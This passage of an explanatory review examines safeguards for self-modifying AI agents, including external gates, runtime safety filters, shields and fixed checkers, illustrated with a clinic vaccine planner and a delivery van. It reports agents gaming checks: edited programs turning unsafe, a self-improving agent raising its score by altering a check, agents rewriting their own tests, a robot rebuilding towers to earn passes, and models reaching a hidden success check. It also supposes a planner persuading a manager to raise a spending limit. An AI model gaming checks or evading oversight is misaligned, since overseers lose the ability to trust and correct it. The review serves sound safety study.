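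Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this after four generations in 72 histories. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct, as did every founder.

New tests exposed the failures, but this didn't always stop the unsafe programs from running. Many self-improving systems keep an archive of earlier programs and their scores, and choose from it. The researchers ran another 48 histories using components from existing systems of this kind. When they ranked the archive by old scores, an unsafe program was still in place after 100 edits in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When they ranked the same archives by current tests, all 48 selected programs passed. On independently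 composed tests that the gate had never used, 6 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 24 under the old scores.

The effect of retesting depends on which programs the system retests. In the 72 histories, retesting only the programs that the language model started its edits from left 22 unsafe programs running, the same number as retesting nothing. On the main tests, retesting the programs selected to run left none, even when the edits still started from unsafe code.

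The gate can also detect a failure without correcting it. If the current program and both candidates fail, a simple rule is to keep the current program because no better one is available. This leaves an unsafe program running even though the gate rejected it. The researchers compared this rule with one that restores the founder, starting from the same 42 failed programs. The current program and both candidates all failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these cases, while returning to the founder restored it in all of them.

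That result follows almost directly from the rules, because the founder was known to be correct. It is still a useful warning that a gate that can only refuse updates can't stop a running program that has become unsafe since the gate approved it.

### Recovering from a failure

Recovery also depends on which program the system edits next. Zhang and colleagues had three weaker language models try to repair the same 42 failed programs over six generations. Fourteen of the 42 histories still ended with an unsafe program when the models edited the current, failed code, compared with only one when they edited the founder. The models received the same tests and the same information about failures in both cases. The difference varied widely between models. Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point, while Qwen3 Coder had the largest gap. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left far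 fewer failures overall.

A system can do harm before it ends up safe. In a separate group of histories that began with correct programs, every history edited by Sonnet also ended with a correct program, but some had run unsafe programs in between. In the clinic, a final check in December would not undo an unauthorised order from June. The researchers therefore recommend running a stored program that passes the current tests while the search for a repair continues, and pausing the system if no stored program passes.

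The system still benefited from self-improvement with these precautions in place. In the main study, one version ran the full set of tests from the start, and another went back to an earlier program that passed current checks whenever necessary. Both finished with only correct programs, whose running costs were on average more than 43% below the founder's. This figure excludes the cost of testing, which can exceed the savings if the system uses each program only briefly.

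The founder is a fixed fallback here, and it works well because the original procedure remained correct when the rules changed. In a further experiment, however, a rule change made every stored program invalid, including the founder, and only a pause prevented unsafe actions until the editor produced a repair. Pausing is safe when the danger is an unauthorised action, but it is less suitable for the clinic, where a planner that places no orders will eventually leave patients without vaccine. The study also assumes that the tests are correct and that somebody outside the system states the new rules, so it doesn't address what happens if the clinic's circumstances change and nobody updates the tests.

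### Safeguards inside code the agent can rewrite

In these experiments, the gate was outside the programs being revised. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal argument for keeping it there. They prove as a corollary that if a program can rewrite all of its own source code, nothing in that code, including a safety rule, is unconditionally protected.

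Their model is a program that contains a complete description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, which also produced the planner that defeats its gate, guarantees that such programs exist. At each step the program e reads its own source, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Here f_T is the simulation, V is the evaluator and M is the modification procedure. The successor then runs and repeats the process.

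The proof shows that a chain of such steps can lead to any source code. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modification procedure that works through all possible texts in order, storing each as inactive data. Eventually the stored text is the desired program, and one more step installs it. The program can also replace the code that carries out its modifications, by installing the new version as data, handing control to it and then overwriting the old version.

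If the clinic's £10,000 limit were a line in the planner's own source code, some chain of changes would delete it. The designer could add an evaluator that rejects any planner without the line, but the evaluator would be in the same source code, so another chain would delete the evaluator first. By the corollary, unconditional protection requires a boundary that the program cannot write to, located outside it in hardware, separate software or an institution.

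The corollary shows what full write access permits, but not how likely an agent is to remove a safeguard. The proof relies on a chosen modification procedure and evaluator, which a given program may not have. A program whose procedure always returns its source unchanged will never delete anything, although it could with a different procedure. Holtman's agent could also rewrite its safety layer, but it usually had a reason to keep it.

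Few present-day agents also have the full write access that the theorem assumes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves describe the self-modification of Gödel Agent, a well-known system, as partial, because it rewrites the code that directs its language model but not the model. If the clinic's planner can edit its instructions and notes while the spending routine runs on the payment terminal, the theorem doesn't apply to the routine. The terminal is already the kind of outside boundary that the corollary requires. The theorem isn't needed to show that the planner can delete lines from the files it can edit.

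The model also leaves out what an agent can do without changing its source code. A planner with no access to the payment terminal can still persuade the manager to raise the limit by sending her an alarming forecast. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe human and institutional oversight as the natural boundary, and at present the only one, though their corollary also allows for hardware and separate software, which the planner can't persuade. But someone has to hold the password to those too, and the agent could persuade that person. An outside boundary therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for the agent to remove a safeguard.

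### Why frozen weights don't fix the agent

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that asking whether a model has been retrained since its last safety assessment, as companies and regulators often do, misses an important kind of change in coding agents. An agent with frozen weights may still rewrite its tools, its tests and the way it divides up its work. Under their safety frameworks, the large AI companies do test models inside good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold that changes between assessments may go unexamined.

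The formal argument concerns how much an agent can improve. Suppose the quality of its work has a maximum of 1 and currently stands at 0.4. All its future gains can add up to at most 0.6, so no more than 12 rounds of revision can each add 0.05, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the weights set the maximum, freezing them guarantees that improvement will eventually level off, but not that it will do so steadily. An agent might seem to have stopped improving, then write a script that lets it test changes it previously couldn't check, and start improving again with the same weights.

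This rests on two assumptions that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state but don't prove: that a new scaffold can let the agent find solutions it couldn't reach before, and that the weights set a limit no scaffold can raise. The second is doubtful if the scaffold can call on other models, as the clinic's planner would by subscribing to an outside forecasting service. To test the first, they propose keeping one model fixed and adding abilities in stages: no tools, then running tests, then searching code, and finally writing tools that the agent keeps for later rounds. If the agent can't solve more tasks at the later stages, their hypothesis is wrong. They have not run the experiment. Their data on existing coding agents show shrinking gains, but human programmers before AI tools also made smaller changes as a session went on, so the pattern could have an ordinary explanation.

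Their argument is about ability, and an agent can improve without changing its goal. The evidence that frozen weights don't preserve behaviour comes from the other experiments. In Tallam's study, the same version of gpt-4.1-mini scored 2.0 or 7.0 for decisiveness depending on the text in its self-description. The trading agents drifted even though only the record in front of them changed. A model with frozen weights responds the same way to any given input, apart from chance variation, but a self-modifying agent changes its own input.

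Frozen weights can still limit the effect of some changes. Tallam points out that a model's safety training often outweighs simple edits to its instructions, so if a planner rewrote its self-description to permit fraud, the model might still refuse to commit it. The weights then act a little like a fixed baseline, but only for what the training covered, and no training prepared the model to protect this clinic's need for 200 doses of vaccine. Freezing the weights also doesn't stop an agent from changing the tests in the scaffold around them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its scaffold but not its weights, has raised its score by altering a check.

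An auditor who recorded only the model's version would conclude that the clinic's planner had not changed since installation, even if it had replaced its instructions, filled its memory with bargains and written new code for placing orders.

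## Learners held to a fixed safety filter or a fixed success checker

Control engineers often put a fixed safety filter between software they can't verify and the machine it controls. The filter doesn't depend on how the software works, so it still applies when the software changes. A learner may also have a fixed checker that judges which of its attempts succeeded. Success checkers have a much worse record than safety filters, largely because success is harder to judge than safety and because the learner is trained to pass them.

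### The Simplex architecture

The best-known filter design is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as using simplicity to control complexity. An advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. It can be a neural network or anything else that performs well, even if nobody can prove it safe. A baseline controller is simple enough to verify and keeps the machine safe, though it may do the machine's job badly. A decision module applies a fixed rule to choose between them. It switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one might cause unsafe behaviour, and can switch back once the machine is safe and stable, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller is a predefined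 manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from it, can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 20 m/s is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

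Neither definition mentions the advanced controller, so engineers can replace it without proving the system safe again. *S3A* also uses the architecture to protect against malware in the advanced controller, by running the other two parts on a separate processor. This is about as much protection as a fixed monitor could offer with a self-modifying agent. Even if the upper level rewrites itself completely or becomes hostile, the limit still holds as long as the upper level can't access the other processor.

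### A braking rule and worn tyres

Suppose a self-driving van brings the clinic its vaccine, and the van's planner rewrites its own driving code. The baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the van needs a gap of

v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how quickly they slow it down. At 20 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², the van travels 10 m during the delay and 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m. The formula has no term for the planner. The van needs the same 50 m with its original planner, with the hundredth successor, or with a planner that is trying to crash.

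A real rule needs a small margin because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the planner can accelerate at 3 m/s², then by the next check the van could be 2 m closer and moving at 20.3 m/s. The van would then need 51.4 m to stop, so the rule has to switch at about 53.4 m.

If the tyres wear down and braking falls to 4 m/s², the braking distance rises from 40 m to 50 m, and the van needs a gap of 60 m. The original 50 m rule is then unsafe, although nobody has changed it. If the rule triggers braking 50 m from an obstacle, the van will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

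How well a fixed rule works depends on the facts its designer built into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. These rules take little compute to run, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying safety certificates, and restrictive certificates make the rules overcautious. If the clinic assumed a worst case from the start, such as an icy road with braking of 2 m/s², the required gap would be 110 m, and the van would hardly be able to drive in town.

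Some versions of Simplex do more of the calculation while the machine is running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the set of positions a vehicle could reach, and switches controllers if that set meets an obstacle or the positions another vehicle could reach. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe with runtime checks. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. These checks allow much more capable baseline controllers, but they still have to predict how the machine will move. If a van's model assumes new tyres and the tyres are worn, its calculated stopping distance will be wrong, whether the calculation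 is made in advance or while the van is moving.

The clinic could instead measure the braking regularly and update a. This changes a number in the rule but not the requirement that the van always be able to stop. The measurements then need protection too, because if they come from ordinary journeys, a planner that brakes hard only on dry roads will make the brakes look better than they are.

### Shields for learning agents

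Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The designer writes a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It might require that the van never enter the ambulance bay until the barrier is up. An algorithm combines the requirement with a simplified model of the environment to produce a shield. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the shield replaces any action that would break the requirement with a safe one, such as turning right.

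*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, so the learner can change freely. The learner also performed better with a shield in several of the paper's experiments. The main drawback is that somebody must supply at least a rough model of when each action is unsafe. The paper describes this as unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

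A planner that trains with a shield may also come to rely on it. If the shield always steers the van away from the ambulance bay without penalizing the planner, training gives the planner no incentive to learn to steer away itself. The planner could then be dangerous in a van without the shield.

Shields and Simplex filters constrain the planner's actions but don't give it a goal. A van can obey the braking rule and stay out of the ambulance bay without ever leaving its parking space, or after its planner has switched from delivering vaccine to selling gloves. The filter enforces its constraint however many times the planner modifies itself, but the goal is part of the planner, so self-modification can change it.

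### A checker that was wrong about 91% of its passes

To hold a learner to a goal, a monitor has to detect when the learner has achieved it, which is usually much harder than measuring a gap. Nobody has a formula for deciding whether a robot has put a box of vaccine away properly, so designers often train a checker on examples or let the agent build one.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that improve robots by writing control programs, trying them out and saving useful code and notes for later tasks. In most of the simulated experiments, a hidden judge scored the programs. In the self-exploration experiments, the agent practised without a judge or task instructions, so it had to invent its own exercises and build its own success detector.

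In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 built a checker for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the checker on 16 episodes. Nothing had moved in the three failures, so a checker that counted any movement as success could have classified all 16 correctly. The checker later passed 699 rollouts (attempts at a task), and about 636 of those passes (91%) were wrong. This figure doesn't show how many good attempts the checker rejected.

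The damage spread because a pass was also the robot's signal to stop, so 637 rollouts ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent also saved the checker's verdict in its notes as a fact, and that note carried over to every later session.

The run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up but without that checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The checker probably explains a good part of the difference, but three runs are too few to tell how much, because two runs with identical set-ups elsewhere in the study differed by 20.9 points.

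Wang and colleagues recommend that a checker written by the agent should decide when practice stops only if an independent check confirms its verdict. They also recommend recording where each memory came from, so that it can be validated again. They didn't test these rules, but the first would have helped here. Because 91% of passes were wrong, independently checking two at random would have found an error more than 99% of the time.

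An accurate checker can also overstate a learner's ability if the learner controls what it examines. In the experiments with physical robots, an external evaluator judged each attempt, and practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six runs reached ten, but only one of them then succeeded on all ten scenes that a human operator had set up, and two succeeded on only four. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. When Opus practised pushing a T-shaped block onto an outline, 10 of its 64 starting positions required a turn of more than 90°, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

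In another task, the robot had to build the tallest tower it could, but the evaluator passed each placement that left the tower taller than before. Claude Fable 5.1 reached about eight cubes in its third hour. It then kept building towers of five or six cubes, knocking them down and starting again. By the end, 88 of its 106 placements had passed. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't prove the feedback caused the rebuilding, but the robot could keep earning passes this way indefinitely without getting closer to a new record.

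### How a fixed checker loses accuracy

The checker Opus built was poor from the start because its few examples included no failure that looked at all like a success. A checker that is accurate at first can also become less accurate as the learner changes.

One cause is that the learner reaches situations unlike those the checker was built on. Some robots, for example, judge an attempt by signals from inside their own policy. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such methods, these signals measure whether behaviour looks reliable or familiar to the policy, not whether the task succeeded. A habitual mistake can therefore be judged a success. Another cause is limited sensing. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that even an automatic check of a robot's grasp can miss what it doesn't sense, and that learning can then reinforce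 the error.

The other cause is selection. Suppose a robot puts boxes of vaccine in a clinic's fridge, and a camera passes each box it sees on the shelf. The robot places half the boxes properly at the back of the shelf, where the camera misses one in five. It leaves 1% on the front edge, where the camera always sees them but they fall when the door closes. The rest end up on the floor and never pass. After each round, the robot copies the methods that passed, in proportion to how often they passed.

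| Round | Boxes placed properly | Boxes on the edge | Attempts that pass | Passes that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 41% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 80% | 3% |
| 11 | 84% | 16% | 83% | 19% |
| 21 | 37% | 63% | 93% | 68% |

The chance that the camera passes a given kind of placement never changes. But a box on the edge is 1.25 times as likely to pass as one at the back, and this advantage multiplies every round. The camera's check helps a lot at first because it eliminates the boxes on the floor. After that, the robot gets worse at placing boxes even though its pass rate keeps rising.

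Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, to imitate a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. They then optimised answers against the smaller, fixed model. The smaller model's scores kept rising, but the larger model's scores rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, and someone who sees only the smaller model's scores can't tell when the fall begins.

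SEAR describes a recent, milder case. The agents could submit programs for scoring on a fixed set of ten starting positions, and the system kept the program with the best score. GPT-5.6-sol submitted about twice as often as any other model. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, when the system picked the best of three short attempts, GPT-5.6-sol's chosen programs lost 6.6 points on new starting positions. Opus's programs lost nothing, and the other three models' programs lost 2 points or less. The models differ in many other ways, but this is the result to expect if each extra submission is another chance to suit the ten positions by luck.

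Tests for computer code can have the same weakness. *Veritas* (2026) warns that a self-improvement loop with a flawed verifier will optimise for the flaw instead of the task, and notes that in one set of 500 tasks, 26 had tests that accepted wrong patches. Its own system's verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is generally safer but doesn't rule out over-optimisation. In the first two rounds, the fridge camera also wrongly rejected far more placements than it wrongly accepted, and the robot still went on to learn bad placements.

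Fixed checkers can still be useful. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) trained robot policies on those of their own attempts that a separate visual verifier had approved. The policies improved consistently, and training on the approved attempts was about as efficient as training on expert demonstrations. The results of the second round in the fridge example would look just as encouraging.

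### A fixed audit that the learner can't see

Selection does less damage if the learner knows less about the checker. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that wrote programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests that judged it. The researchers also measured performance under conditions the model never saw.

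Without any protection, the tests became nearly useless for judging the programs. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but under the hidden conditions 15 of the 35 scored below the reference for random play.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

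α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how differently the evidence is distributed in the two cases, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Unlike the general impossibility result for gates, this limit concerns missing information. For example, if the robot moves the object in nearly every failure as well as every success, a checker that looks only for movement can't be made accurate by adjusting it.

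Their remedy, called SEAL, adds a fixed audit on hidden versions of the game. If the current program scores b on the audit, the system accepts a new one that scores c only if

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

δ_min and ρ set how much loss the audit tolerates. The only feedback the model receives is whether the system accepted its program. After a rejection, the system restores the previous program and its tests. The audit is fixed but its baseline is rolling, so small losses within the tolerance can add up.

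On the game Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models tested. Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers revealed the audit scores after rejections, five of the six models scored lower than with the audit scores hidden, and one scored the same. This supports keeping the audit secret, though each average comes from only three runs, and the runs sometimes varied enormously.

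A smaller comparison gave each method the same number of proposed programs. The average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests and kept the previous program after a rejection, and 15.4 with SEAL. About four fifths of SEAL's improvement was therefore achieved without the hidden audit. In this comparison, being able to reject a change and keep a working program seems to have mattered more than who wrote the tests.

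Even a hidden audit can lead a system to accept a worse program. In one run, a new program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but its performance under separate hidden conditions fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The system accepted it, then rejected the next 19 proposals because they did worse on the audit. These rejections prevented any further large loss but also kept the worse program in place.

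Removing the obvious way to reach a check is also not enough to keep it hidden. In a pilot for SEAR, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's own success check from the agents, but Opus and GPT-5.6-sol each found another way to reach it within a single session.

### Updating the checker without losing the standard

A fixed checker will eventually face attempts it can't judge, so it makes sense to update it, but the standard may then change along with the learner. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that a revised verifier can't be judged only by its own acceptance standard, and that accepting more updates doesn't show that it is better. If someone retrains the fridge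 camera on its own passes from the twenty-first round, for example, most of its examples of success will be boxes on the edge.

There is some evidence that a checker can change together with a learner and stay useful. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) updates the verifier that decides whether a revised piece of writing should replace a draft. In one test, an updated verifier scored 360 proposed revisions and selected 94. In outside judgements, 73 of the selected revisions beat the draft, 7 lost to it, and 14 tied. This shows that the updated verifier mostly chose real improvements. Showing that the update itself helped would require the same count for the revisions that the original verifier selected.

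In the paper's other test, which bears more directly on that, the system tried a new criterion on pairs of texts constructed to differ in a known way before adopting it. These pairs stayed the same as the verifier changed. The researchers then tested two of the updates on a separate, frozen set of ordinary responses, where the verifier's gain from selecting between responses rose by 10.16 and 4.69 points.

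This is probably the main difference from Guo's unprotected agents, which also revised their checks as they went along but had no outside test of whether the new checks were better. The frozen pairs provide a fixed test of the verifier, though they can also become less reliable if the system keeps choosing verifiers that do well on them. They should stay reliable longer than a frozen checker, because a learner may make thousands of attempts for each update to its verifier.

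A frozen set of examples also can't include kinds of mistakes the learner hasn't made yet. For the fridge robot, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the old examples and regularly add a random sample of recent attempts, including rejected ones, that a person has inspected. A new checker would have to do better on the recent attempts without getting the old examples wrong. The clinic should also keep the old checker to tell whether a rise in the pass rate comes from the robot or from the new checker.

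The van's braking rule is easier to update than the fridge checker because its formula includes the requirement to stop in time, so only the measurement of the brakes has to change. The fridge checker has only examples of what the clinic wants, so someone who knows what counts as properly stored vaccine has to open the fridge and label new examples.

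## Innate drives in the human brain

The human brain may contain a natural version of the fixed monitors that engineers have built or proposed. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that a small and mostly innate part of the brain supplies rewards to a much larger part that learns. If he is right, people learn under a largely fixed reward function, and the way their goals change over a lifetime is evidence about how well such a function preserves goals.

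### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes calls the larger part of the brain the Learning Subsystem. It makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum (a deeper structure that helps select actions), the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks it "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only with experience. Genes still specify how it learns and how its regions connect. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth.

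Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires, because both consist of many specific rules with little in common. When the body is cold, the Steering Subsystem raises goosebumps. When the body is short of food, it produces hunger, makes food more rewarding, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules bypass learning. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run. A mouse that had to learn this response might not survive its first encounter with a hawk.

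Other circuits send training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning machinery, and Byrnes attributes much of the difference in what they learn to these signals. In his deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's brainstem rewards high social status. The Steering Subsystem mainly influences behavior by supplying reward, though it can also trigger some actions by itself.

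The genes can specify a detector for an expanding dark shape, but not for learned concepts such as debt, grades and soy sauce, because they can't determine in advance which neurons will represent those concepts. An innate circuit therefore can't connect directly to those neurons. This is also why the Steering Subsystem has its own visual processing, in a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus. The visual cortex might learn to recognise an approaching bird, but that learning isn't guaranteed, and an innate escape circuit couldn't be wired in advance to the neurons involved.

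### How a thought earns its reward

Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connects the two subsystems. There may be hundreds or thousands of them in the Learning Subsystem, each trained to predict one innate signal, such as salivation, goosebumps or crying. His example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and wants to eat again:

1. His cortex generates a thought, such as phoning the bakery to order the cake.
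2. The Thought Assessors turn the thought into a list of predictions. This one will probably lead to a sweet taste and some salivation, and it seems good overall.
3. Circuits in the Steering Subsystem combine these predictions with their own information about hunger, pain or nausea. They produce a signal for how good the thought is, which Byrnes calls valence.
4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and generates another.
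5. When he finally takes a bite, taste signals reach the brainstem directly. If the cake is better than the Thought Assessors predicted, a correction signal adjusts them, and later thoughts of the cake have a higher valence.

The innate circuits can respond to the plan without any representation of cakes, bakeries or telephones. The same arrangement might explain more complicated feelings. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. No innate circuit can recognise an admired scientist, but a Thought Assessor could learn that such situations tend to come before the innate reaction that underlies shame.

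At step 3, the Steering Subsystem can adopt the Thought Assessors' estimate of the valence or override it. Byrnes suspects that it often does something in between, such as taking a weighted average:

v = w × g + (1 − w) × s.

Here g is the learned estimate, s is the innate circuits' own estimate, and w is the weight on the learned one. Suppose Byrnes is deciding whether to call and order a cake for next week. On a scale from −10 to 10, with invented numbers, the learned estimate is 6, but he feels sick today, so the innate estimate is −8. If w is 0.9, the valence is 4.6 and he makes the call. If w is 0.5, the valence is −1 and he drops the idea, although he knows he will feel fine next week.

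When w is 1, the innate circuits copy a prediction from the part of the brain that they steer. The clinic would be similar if its routine based the daily point on the planner's own stock forecast and checked the fridge only when a delivery arrived. The check still matters, because the bite of cake corrects the prediction whether or not the person wants it to. Byrnes sees this as a defence against wireheading, since people can't just decide what their Thought Assessors will predict. They can influence the predictions indirectly by choosing what to think about, as when someone imagines kittens shivering in the rain to make themselves cry.

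### Evidence for the division

The idea of an instinctive part of the brain beneath a more intelligent one resembles the now-discredited triune-brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory held that evolution added first a reptilian brain, then a limbic system for emotion and finally a neocortex for intelligence. It was discredited partly because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers.

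Byrnes admits the resemblance but divides the brain by how its parts work, and he thinks both of his subsystems are ancient. He also draws the boundary differently. MacLean grouped the hippocampus with the hypothalamus, for example, whereas Byrnes assigns the hippocampus to the Learning Subsystem and the hypothalamus to the Steering Subsystem. He does not limit the Steering Subsystem to base urges. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, also place the innate drives behind compassion, curiosity and social bonding there.

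Chen and Macosko's review presents some of the best physical evidence for the division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain classify neurons by their active genes. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more types for their size. One would expect this if the first group runs general-purpose learning and the second stores many separate rules. But a region could repeat the same few cell types and still have innate wiring for particular tasks, so the pattern doesn't prove that the cortex learns from scratch. The review was not peer-reviewed when it appeared, and it is not independent confirmation, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea.

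Stimulation experiments are more direct evidence that deep circuits produce drives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea. Chen and Macosko also cite case studies in which stimulating the human midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity.

The claim that the cortex starts out useless is more controversial. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition favours innate mental modules. He also says most neuroscientists haven't explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so it is hard to tell how many would agree with him.

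If Byrnes is right, anything useful that newborn babies do must come from the Steering Subsystem or from learning in the womb. Some researchers do argue that the brainstem controls most of a newborn's movements, but experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, or just stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. Older babies are a poor test of his claim because by three months they have had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

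If the cortex does contain innate modules, some innate motives might be located in the same tissue that learns. The brain would then have no clean boundary between a monitor and a changeable upper level. Even Asterisk's sympathetic essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and notes that Byrnes's account of how Thought Assessors fit into the brain's anatomy is incomplete.

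### Fixed rewards and changing goals

Byrnes distinguishes an innate drive from an explicit goal. Liking sweet tastes is a drive, while wanting a slice of prinsesstårta is a goal that depends on the drive, a memory of the cake and some knowledge of bakeries. Someone who has never heard of the cake can have the same drive without the goal. Chen and Macosko compare this to the chess program AlphaZero, which receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. All its elaborate strategies come from that one rule, which doesn't refer to individual pieces such as bishops.

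A person's goals can therefore change a great deal while the reward function stays the same. If Byrnes moved to a town with no Swedish bakery and discovered mango, he might stop wanting the cake even though he liked sugar as much as before. The fixed reward would still influence what he wanted to eat, but it wouldn't preserve his original goal.

The post *social agency* disputes Byrnes's account of how people get from a drive to a plan. It suggests that Byrnes orders the cake because he has learned from other people to associate food with ordering it, not because his brain derives the plan from a model of the world. Each explanation could be right for some decisions. To the extent that the post is right, people's goals depend more on the habits of those around them and less on their innate rewards.

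Reward can also depend on something learned. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk's essay describes how the young bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The instinct to copy an older bird may be innate, but the song used as the standard is learned, so two birds with identical instincts can find different songs rewarding.

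### Contraception

Drives exist because they helped an animal's ancestors leave descendants. Evolution has no intentions, but if we treat having descendants as the original goal, we can ask how well the drives preserve it. Genes can't reward that goal directly. As Byrnes points out, they can't specify which neurons will represent the concept of having many biological descendants, and some people never form the concept. Genes instead reward things that usually led to descendants in the past, such as sex. *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that a fondness for children may be another such proxy, perhaps a slightly more robust one.

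The sex drive is a proxy for reproduction, and contraception lets people satisfy it without having children. A couple who use condoms can have as strong a sex drive as their ancestors and find sex just as rewarding, but the drive no longer leads to the outcome that made it useful. The clinic's planner did something similar when it satisfied the stock check with no vaccine in the fridge. The couple aren't cheating, though, because having as many descendants as possible was never their goal.

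A drive can also become maladaptive without any such cleverness if the environment changes, as it did when worn tyres made the van's braking rule unsafe. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. Because of climate change, the migration and the growth no longer coincide, but the caribou still migrate according to day length.

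### Hunger strikes

Hunger strikers still feel the drive to eat but refuse to satisfy it. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who previously modelled how the brain makes decisions, uses them to argue that people can change their top-level goals by reasoning. He says their original goals came from drives that kept them alive, but on reflection they decided that something else mattered more, and some died for it. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that people can question whether they want to feel thirsty, but can't decide to stop feeling it.

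These observations are compatible. Hunger strikers still get hungry, so the drive has survived. It can make fasting miserable and eating attractive, but it can't stop them from refusing the next meal.

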